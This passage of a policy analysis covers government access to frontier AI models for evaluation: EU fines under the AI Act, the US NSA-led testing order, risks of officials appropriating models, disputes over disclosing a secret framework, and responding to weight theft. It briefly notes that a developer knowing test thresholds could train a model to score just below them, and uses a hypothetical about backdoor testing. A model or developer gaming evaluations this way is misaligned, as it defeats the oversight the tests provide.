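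The Act does not define "strictly necessary" or describe a secure way to share secrets with officials, as Gauci notes. A company could use the lack of a definition to challenge the scope of a request in court. The 2026 regulation has since dealt with another of Gauci's complaints by allowing the Commission, in formal proceedings, to set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality.

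### A test for objections

A regulator can put five questions to a developer that objects on security grounds.

| Question | Supports the objection | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat specific? | The developer names an attacker, what they would take and how | The developer says only that the model is powerful |
| Who else has the same access? | A few employees under tight controls | Contractors, customers or another government |
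| Would a less exposing setup answer the regulator's question? | Yes, and the developer offers it | No, or the regulator has already chosen the least exposing one |
| What evidence does the developer offer? | Incident records, test results or an outside security review | Its own assurance |
| By when will access start? | A date, with a list of what must happen first | Open-ended talks |

A regulator should compare the access it wants with access of the same kind that others have had, and ask what security conditions those users had to meet. For example, a contractor who labels data has no access to weights, so the contractor's having an account doesn't show whether a regulator should have access to weights.

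Anthropic's position on Mythos does badly on most of these questions, at least on the public evidence. The threat was specific in that the company had described what the model could do, but no one publicly explained how a hacker would exploit ENISA's access in particular. Large American companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase already had the preview. Dragos and Cisco kept it after the June order, according to Constantin.

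ENISA was not asking for weights, so there was hardly a less exposing way to give it access. Anthropic could still have asked for named users, approved computers and a limit to defensive work, and the eventual arrangement included that limit. If those terms were acceptable in September, the company should have been able to explain why they were not acceptable in May. The reason may be that the EU was slow to build its side of the arrangement. The Commission and ENISA are developing a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but Techzine reports that it was not due until the end of 2026.

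No date for access was ever public. The Commission could not impose one while access was voluntary. Since 2 August, any decision demanding access under Article 92 has had to include a time limit.

The June order should be considered separately because it was a legal barrier, not Anthropic's own judgement of the risk. When a developer cites a foreign government's order, the regulator should ask to see it, check which people and models it covers, and ask whether the developer has applied for a licence. If the developer is waiting for an answer, the regulator should raise the matter with the other government, as Brussels did with Washington in June. Once the order expires, the developer can no longer use it to justify refusing access.

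### Fines for refusing access

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million. The 15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million.

The Commission can impose this fine if a developer intentionally or negligently fails to provide access for an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the failure and whether the fine is proportionate. A developer that was obeying a foreign order would therefore have a good argument for a small fine or none. Before deciding, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce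 or increase the fine.

The same limit applies if a developer answers a formal request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material. The Commission can therefore test a security objection by formally asking which contractors have access to a model and what incidents the developer has recorded, because an exaggerated or selective answer would be risky for the company.

It is doubtful whether the Commission could have fined Anthropic over Mythos. Anthropic was negotiating with ENISA, which cannot itself demand access, and there is no public sign that the Commission issued a decision under Article 92. The Act also covers only models placed on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that a restricted preview did not count as placing Mythos on the market.

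A fine may also come too late to be useful. Uuk points out that the Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses, but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. A developer that expected only a single fine after months of procedure might decide that the delay was worth paying for.

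## When a national security agency does the evaluating

A developer can trust an evaluator to keep its secrets and still worry about how else the government might use them. The worry is greatest when the evaluator is an intelligence agency, which has its own uses for a model that can break into computers. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

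### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. The final version allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft.

The NSA, the Treasury and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for 30 days before releasing them to what the Federal Register text calls "other trusted partners". Public release can come later still, so officials could have a model well over a month before customers do. The test measures only hacking, so a model that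 could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

A developer can decline to give access and still be covered. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The order makes access subject to five kinds of protection:

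- confidentiality;
- cybersecurity;
- safeguards against insiders;
- protection of intellectual property;
- limits on use and disclosure.

It defines none of them. The limit on use matters most here because it is the order's only direct safeguard against officials using a model for another purpose. The order leaves it to the framework to specify which uses are prohibited.

Two other clauses limit the order's legal force. One rules out using the order's section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. A separate Just Security article argues that the administration could not have created one anyway without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. The other, which is standard in executive orders, denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government. A developer that believed the NSA had misused its model would therefore need another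 legal basis for a claim, such as a signed agreement, which it should insist on before giving access.

### What is known about the framework

According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration completed the framework by its August deadline but still had not published it in October. Most of what is known about its terms comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

| Reported point | Basis |
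|---|---|
| Up to 30 days of access, with the five protections | The published order |
| Framework complete by the deadline | An unnamed White House official |
| Limits on which employees can use a model, high-security storage and detailed access logs | Unnamed people briefed on White House meetings |
| Review by officials from several agencies | The same |
| Models with published weights excluded | The same |
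| Several models rejected or pulled back | One journalist's report, with no source identified |

The official spoke to Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, which also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The storage and logging terms, reported in Axios' *Scoop*, are sensible precautions against theft, and the logs would help an inspector. But "high-security environments" could mean the developer's computers or the government's, so it is unclear whether the government would hold a copy of the weights. None of the reported terms specifies what officials may do with a model once they have access.

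Some of this may already be out of date. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include models with published weights. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

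In the most important recent report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models, and some may be cases that were already public, such as the June export order against Anthropic. If the administration has also blocked other models in secret, the process works much like the licence that the order disclaims. No public report since October describes a change to the protections for developers.

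### Why use an intelligence agency at all

An intelligence agency already has much of what a civilian evaluator would have to build. Its staff hold clearances that can take more than six months to obtain, and its buildings and networks are designed for classified work. It also knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge whether a model would give them anything new. CAISI has had trouble hiring, but it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so VandeHei overstates the case in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models.

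Encryption shows why this knowledge matters. According to VandeHei, at least three developers told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break some encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. The NSA then warned the public and published guidance on moving to stronger encryption. Few civilian agencies could have judged how serious the finding was.

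The same example shows the conflict of interest. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so a new way to defeat encryption is useful to it until its targets upgrade. In this case it issued a warning, which counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also used what the companies told it.

The conflict has an older precedent. In 2014 NIST withdrew its recommendation of a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had helped develop the method, and documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had deliberately weakened it. If so, the NSA used a trusted technical role to help its spying.

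Secure buildings do not prevent every leak. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he leaked NSA documents in 2013. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and other attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

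### Testers who also want to use the models

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA is therefore supposed to adopt the models it has to test.

NSA officials have not clearly separated testing AI models from acquiring them. An article about the testing programme, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), reported that Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, wants access to all models. Executive Gov, a trade publication, described the same effort as a way to acquire the best AI more quickly. An agency can have good reasons for both, but a developer needs to know whether it is agreeing to testing or acquisition.

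The NSA also has close ties to the people who carry out cyberattacks. One officer has normally led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, since Cyber Command was created. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between models from any supplier, and that in April the NSA and CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview, while CISA did not. Claw Times, a minor website relaying a Bloomberg report, described the NSA comparing Mythos with the agency's own tools for finding software flaws. That comparison is a reasonable test of the model's abilities, but a prospective user would also want the results.

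No known public report shows that the NSA, CAISI or AISI has misused access it received for an evaluation. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because much of the work is secret and misuse could stay hidden for a long time. The fear of appropriation is therefore based on the agencies' incentives and on how governments have behaved in other settings.

### What a government could take, and what the law allows

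| What the government might do | Law that could permit it | Law or promise that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model in offensive operations | Laws authorising military and intelligence hacking | A limit on use in the access agreement |
| Copy the developer's methods | For patented methods, a statute that allows government use in return for compensation | The access agreement; the constitutional rule on taking property |
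| Press for contracts or shares | Ordinary powers to buy, and to choose suppliers | Procurement law; the constitutional ban on punishing speech |
| Compel supply | Defense Production Act | Limits in the Act and its regulations |
| Seize the model | Possibly an old clause of the Military Selective Service Act | *Youngstown* (1952); the duty to pay compensation |

American law gives a developer little protection against an agency using its access for offensive operations. Congress has authorised the Defense Department to conduct cyber operations, and the main federal law against hacking exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. Any limit would have to come from the terms of access.

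Those terms should cover what the model produces as well as the model itself. Suppose the NSA tests a model on the software in a popular router, and the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about. The agency could return the model and still use the flaw to spy on the router's owners. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a 2017 White House policy, officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer about such a flaw or keep it for their own operations. Executive Order 14409 also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but it does not require the NSA to tell the clearinghouse about every flaw that a tested model finds.

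**Copying of methods.** An agency that trains its own models could save a lot of money by copying an unpublished technique. The Trade Secrets Act would not clearly forbid this, because the agency would have disclosed nothing. If a method is patented, the owner can claim compensation under federal law but cannot stop the government from using it. If the method is secret, the developer would have to claim a breach of its agreement or, as Monsanto did, a taking of property. It would first have to discover what the agency had done. Even then, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would harm national security and sometimes ends a case.

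RUSI notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, after the government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. No general statute obliges a developer to sell the government shares, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request. An unnamed source told Axios that the testing framework also relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

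The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to accept contracts that promote national defence and to fulfil them before its other orders. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the government has no statutory power to force developers into the testing programme unless it invokes this Act.

Ordering priority access to a model that the developer already sells is close to the Act's normal use. An order for unreleased weights, or for a version without safeguards, is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, although the department can direct otherwise. A developer could argue that it sells its model's answers and has never sold the weights. The government could reply that the Act covers any company capable of filling the order. No court has settled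 the question for AI models.

The Act also lets the President collect information and inspect property. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Information that a company submits under this power has some protection against disclosure, but the President can lift that protection in the interest of national defence. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a developer that receives an order under the Act should first check that the relevant power is still in force.

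**Seizure.** The Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property lapsed decades ago. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Military Selective Service Act does let the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote that clause for factories and mines, and whether it covers model weights is uncertain. Even if a seizure were lawful, the government would owe compensation. Seizure is the least likely form of appropriation because the government has easier ways to pressure a company.

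### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. Talks over how the department could use Claude later broke down, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

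In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that Hegseth's department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its model Claude as essential.

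The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work that the contract allowed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

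The department's defenders are right that a military cannot depend on a supplier that might disable its tools. But the department could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else, and the designation went further by also restricting the department's contractors. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

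The dispute is good evidence that the government will put heavy pressure on a developer that tries to limit government use of its model. It is not evidence that anyone misused an evaluation, because it concerned a purchase. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which fought Anthropic over limits on use and would have to respect the limits in a testing agreement. RUSI adds that a company with this label has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access.

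The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* how OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. It concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor that was out of favour with the government.

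### Britain's civilian institute

Britain puts a civilian body, AISI, between developers and the intelligence agencies. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs no spying or hacking operations, so developers make their agreements with an organisation that does not need their models for attacks.

The separation is far from complete. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. GCHQ also helps run the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations. When the government set up the taskforce that became AISI, it put GCHQ's director on the advisory board. RUSI sees the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" as one sign of a wider shift towards treating AI as a national security matter.

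British law also makes it easy to pass information to the intelligence services. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may disclose information to an intelligence service for the purposes of its functions without breaching a duty of confidence. A service that obtains information for one of its functions may use it for the others. If AISI passed GCHQ a developer's method for bypassing safeguards so that GCHQ could improve Britain's defences, GCHQ could probably use the method in its own operations too. Data protection and interception laws set some limits, but these mostly concern personal information and private communications.

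Britain's arrangement is still better for developers than giving the lead to an intelligence agency, because an AISI official would have to decide to share the material. A developer could discourage casual sharing by requiring AISI to agree to record what it passes on and to whom. The agreement might not override section 19, but AISI could lose access to the next model by breaking it.

### Three remedies

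**A purpose limit in statute.** The President can rewrite an executive order at any time, and nobody outside the process can check the terms of a secret framework. Congress could instead pass a law that lets evaluators use a model only to assess its risks and help correct them, unless the developer agrees to other uses in a separate contract. The limit should also cover the model's outputs and any methods that evaluators learn, because otherwise it would not apply to the flaw in the router.

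American law already has a model for this in the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. Under the Act, information that an agency collects for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality can be used only for those purposes. The rule also binds the agency's outside agents, and someone who wilfully discloses the information can go to prison for up to five years. An AI statute would need to penalize misuse as well as disclosure. It would probably also need a narrow exception for emergencies, such as when a test reveals a flaw hackers are already exploiting, with a duty to inform Congress afterwards.

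The NSA could give its testers separate managers, computers and storage from the staff who run operations. Operators could still tell testers how real attacks happen, but testers would need written approval to pass back anything about an unreleased model. The agency's history is not encouraging. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended splitting off the NSA's defensive arm, but in 2016 the agency merged its defensive and spying directorates. It set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, under the same director as its spying operations.

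In a stronger version, CAISI would run the tests and the NSA would supply classified questions and advice. That would bring the United States closer to the British arrangement. CAISI would need more staff with security clearances, and the NSA would still learn the results. But fewer people with a use for the model would have access to it.

**Outside inspection.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and take no money from the developers they would assess. These centres could catch technical mistakes but would be less suited to policing appropriation, because the Defense Department sponsors several of them and would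 be the body under suspicion.

An inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees would be more independent of the testers. De Mooy proposes a duty to notify one of them if the reviewing authority fails to report on its work. The inspector's best tool for detecting appropriation would be the access logs that the framework reportedly requires. If a test plan lists five users and the log shows a sixth from Cyber Command, the inspector has something definite to investigate. A log cannot show whether an engineer later reused a training method from memory, so inspection would work better against misuse of the model than against copying.

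The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override when the government restricts a model. Those measures would help a developer whose release the government had blocked, but would do little to protect one whose secrets the government was quietly using.

Until Congress acts, developers can best protect themselves by keeping the model on their own servers, where they can see how much each account uses it and close every account on the thirtieth day. This does not work for classified questions, so for those tests a developer should at least get the purpose limit in writing, with a named official responsible for it.

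## Reporting results, answering disclosure requests and responding to a breach

When a test ends, the evaluator still holds results, notes and company documents that other people will want to read. A developer accused of breaking the law needs to see the evidence, and journalists and competitors can file requests under public access laws. If someone steals a copy, the evaluator has to work out what was taken and whom to tell.

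### How the Commission shares a case file

If an evaluation leads the European Commission to consider fining a developer, the developer has a right to be heard, which it can hardly use without reading the evidence. But the file may contain other companies' secrets, such as a rival's description of its own safeguards. Under Articles 8 and 9 of the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, different readers therefore see different versions of the file.

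The developer can ask for the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The developer then receives every document that the findings mention, with secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer must name in advance, can read the file without redactions. The Commission decides whether they read it electronically or at its premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's value to the defence.

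The right of access does not cover the Commission's own confidential information and internal documents, so it should not normally reach an evaluator's test questions. However, the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If its case depends on a model's answers to secret questions, it may have to show the questions to the developer's outside experts, and should then be cautious about reusing them.

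The Commission can also set a deadline by which the company that supplied a document must justify each claim of secrecy, provide a redacted version and briefly describe the redactions. If the Commission rejects a claim, it must tell the company what it intends to disclose, and the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

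Article 9 covers only information that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. The AI Office can evaluate a model without opening proceedings. The information it obtains that way has only the general protection of Article 78 and the Treaty, and there is no set procedure for objecting.

### One disputed document

Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of failing to test a model properly for backdoors. Developer B, a rival, has sent the Commission a ten-page memo about B's own backdoor tests, and the Commission cites the memo in its preliminary findings to show that A could have done better. B marks all ten pages as secret.

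The Commission asks B to justify this, and B narrows its claim to three passages. The first describes a detection method B has never published, the second gives the staff hours B spends on each test, and the third reports a result B has already published in a safety report.

The Commission accepts the claim for the method and rejects the one for the published result. The claim for the staff hours is harder to decide, because a competitor could learn something about B's costs from them, but A needs them to argue that tests like B's are unaffordable. The Commission tells B that it intends to disclose the figure because A's defence outweighs B's interest in secrecy.

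B objects within the week and offers a range, "200 to 400 hours", instead of the exact number. That would probably be enough for A's argument, and companies often use ranges this way in EU competition cases. If the Commission insists on the exact figure, B can use the extra week to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the disclosure. The Court of Justice held in *AKZO Chemie* (1986), a competition case, that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before sharing the company's secrets with someone else.

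Meanwhile, A's outside experts read the full detection method. They can tell the Commission that it would not have worked on A's model, but they cannot discuss it with A's engineers, who know the model best. Within a week of getting access, they can ask the Commission to let another outside specialist read the method. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when A could not defend itself without that specialist.

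### Requests from the public in the EU

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen, resident or registered organisation can request documents from the Commission without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the General Court.

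The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It normally consults the company that supplied the document, but the company cannot block its release.

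Two judgments suggest different outcomes for a request to disclose an AI evaluation. In *EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that a whole category of documents in a cartel file was confidential, partly because competition law has its own rules on who may see the file. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court allowed the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report because the drug's maker had not shown specifically how the release would harm it.

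Once the Commission opens proceedings against a developer, the file resembles a cartel file, because Regulation 2026/1755 has similar access rules. A request at that stage would probably fail. The report of a routine evaluation that led to no proceedings is closer to the clinical study, so a developer should be ready to defend each passage it wants withheld. No EU court is known to have ruled on such a request.

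### The dispute over the White House framework

The American dispute is about the rules for testing models, not the results of a test. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that in early August an unnamed official acknowledged that the White House's finished framework for reviewing frontier models was unclassified but said the White House would not "broadcast" it. Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Fortune, 2026) reported that officials discussed the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

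Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August. By the end of August, two had not acknowledged the request, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed. It sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to release what they could by the end of September, with an index justifying whatever they withheld.

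The first response was 132 pages long. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (15 September 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI commentator, reported that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. About all he could learn was that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. The answer came on 30 October, in a letter on behalf of all four agencies, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

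| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds under FOIA |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; another secrecy law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; another secrecy law; confidential business information |

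The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused to release the information despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and none has become publicly known since.

The government's case looks strongest for the 28 messages. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and exemption 4 protects that kind of information.

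The government's case for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and an official had called this document unclassified in August. The government can classify a document after someone requests it, but a senior official has to direct each such classification. The exemption for internal deliberations also fits poorly, because the framework is a finished text that officials have discussed with companies. The other secrecy law it cites, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, mainly protects threat information that companies share, but the government wrote the framework itself.

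Even if some passages are exempt, the government must release the rest unless the exempt and non-exempt passages are "inextricably intertwined". The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restated this rule in an unrelated case. A judge can check by reading the seven pages in private, so this part of the dispute need not take long once it comes up for a ruling.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

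The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports two defences of the secrecy, which are national security and that the document is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide test questions and the scores at which a model counts as dangerous, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. But Protect Democracy says it is asking for the procedure, the participants and their terms of participation, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute likewise told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

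Secrecy also keeps the public from judging the regulator. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies excluded from it cannot find out why. In August a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its standards for restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

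Companies that have seen the rules can also prepare for a review earlier than those that have not. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and Stan argued in The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secrecy favours the largest developers. Her article relays a report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview, although Fortune's sources said that several smaller companies attended the August meeting. The advantage is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how large it is without knowing what the seven pages require.

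The critics have the better argument about procedure. The European Commission published its draft rules for evaluations, took comments and then published the final text without revealing any test questions. The concern that the document may change is also easy to address, because the White House could publish a dated version and replace it later.

### What AISI and CAISI publish

The UK's AISI publishes some of its results and has become more willing to name the models it tests. In May 2024 it reported on five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could not tell which company had made each one. Its 2026 report named OpenAI's two Astra models and described the network they broke into.

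CAISI has moved in the opposite direction. In late 2024, under its old name, it published joint reports with AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It later published evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek, including one in May 2026. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was still in place in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)).

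Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible, arguing that this helps other researchers (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). He praised the DeepSeek evaluations for steering businesses away from unsafe models. Those evaluations were also the easiest to publish, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and CAISI had no duty of confidentiality to the company. A testing body that published only on foreign models would give readers a lopsided view of which models are risky.

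Developers' influence over reports before publication is mostly undisclosed. No published agreement gives a developer a veto over what AISI or CAISI reports, but either body might hesitate to annoy a company whose next model it wants to test. Private evaluators sometimes accept more control. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5. A public authority should not agree to that, because readers could not tell whether the company had removed confidential information or embarrassing findings.

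Under the American order, a developer may never see the result of an evaluation. In the EU, Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 do not require the Commission to show a developer the result unless the Commission relies on it in preliminary findings.

A sensible arrangement would give the developer a short, fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to point out errors and secrets, and leave the final decision to the evaluator. Different parts of a report need different treatment:

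| Part of the report | When to publish | What the developer may ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion and scores | When the model is released | Correction of errors; a printed reply |
| General description of the method | With the scores | Removal of details about the model's design |
| A way around the safeguards | After the developer fixes it, or after a deadline such as 90 days | More time, with reasons |
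| Test questions | Only after the evaluator retires them | Nothing, because they belong to the evaluator |

The 90-day deadline comes from ordinary software security, where many researchers give a company about that long to repair a flaw. It keeps the developer from delaying the repair indefinitely. The deadline should be flexible, though, because some weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and publishing the working details of those would mostly help attackers.

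### What to do after a suspected leak

Suppose a monitoring tool at a government site reports that a server holding a model's weights has been sending data to an unknown address. The evaluator will not know what happened for days, but it must make some decisions within the first hour.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Disconnects the server and closes the affected accounts | Follows from general security duties |
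| Preserve logs | Copies logs and memory to storage that an intruder cannot alter | Mostly a matter of internal policy |
| Tell the developer | Calls a named contact the same day | Not in the EU rules on evaluations; elsewhere it depends on the agreement |
| Notify official bodies | Reports to the cyber and data protection authorities | Yes, with deadlines that vary |
| Assess whether weights left | Compares outgoing data with the size of the model | Only as part of the required reports |
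| Warn other governments | Shares signs of the attack and the model's dangerous abilities | The law usually permits it without requiring it |

To contain a leak without losing evidence, staff should disconnect the server from the network but leave it running, because switching it off erases its memory, where traces of the intruder may be. Leaving it running matters even more for a secure enclave, since the chip destroys the encryption key when the enclave stops. If the Commission had the developer's logging disabled for the test, the Commission's own logs may be the only record.

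The evaluator should tell the developer about a breach before confirming that anything was taken. The developer can then change passwords, look for the same intruder on its own network and start fixing any weakness described in a stolen report. A two-month delay, like the OCC's, would be far too long.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer should report the theft of its weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, but the AI Office has no matching deadline for telling the developer if the weights are stolen from the Office.

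**Which bodies to notify.** A 2023 regulation on cybersecurity in EU institutions requires the Commission to send CERT-EU, the institutions' cybersecurity service, an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If a leak includes personal data and puts people at risk, the Commission must also tell the European Data Protection Supervisor within 72 hours.

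American agencies must report incidents to CISA, whose guidelines set a one-hour deadline for the first report, and must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. Incidents on classified systems follow separate channels. In Britain, AISI's department would have 72 hours to report a risky leak of personal data to the Information Commissioner. Under government policy, departments should also report serious cyber incidents to the National Cyber Security Centre, but they have no general statutory duty to do so. None of these rules was written for model weights, and a theft of weights alone might involve no personal data.

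The amount of data that left the server helps show whether a thief has the model's weights. The trillion-weight model from the earlier examples fills a terabyte, or about 125 gigabytes if a thief compresses it to one bit per weight. If reliable logs show that 40 gigabytes left, the thief probably does not have a complete model but could easily have every test report. If 200 gigabytes left, someone has altered the logs, or a hard drive is missing, the thief should be assumed to have a usable copy until the evaluator can show otherwise.

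If a breach might enable attacks, other governments need to know quickly, because the first victims could be anywhere. Article 78 permits such warnings, but the Commission should agree the necessary confidentiality arrangements with countries outside the EU in advance. A first warning can often describe the kind of attack to expect without revealing the developer's secrets, because potential victims, such as hospitals, don't need to know how the model works.

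### Who could claim compensation

**Claims against the EU.** Under Article 340 of the EU Treaty, the Union must pay for damage its institutions or staff cause in their work. A developer would have to bring its claim to the General Court within five years and prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct link between the breach and the damage.

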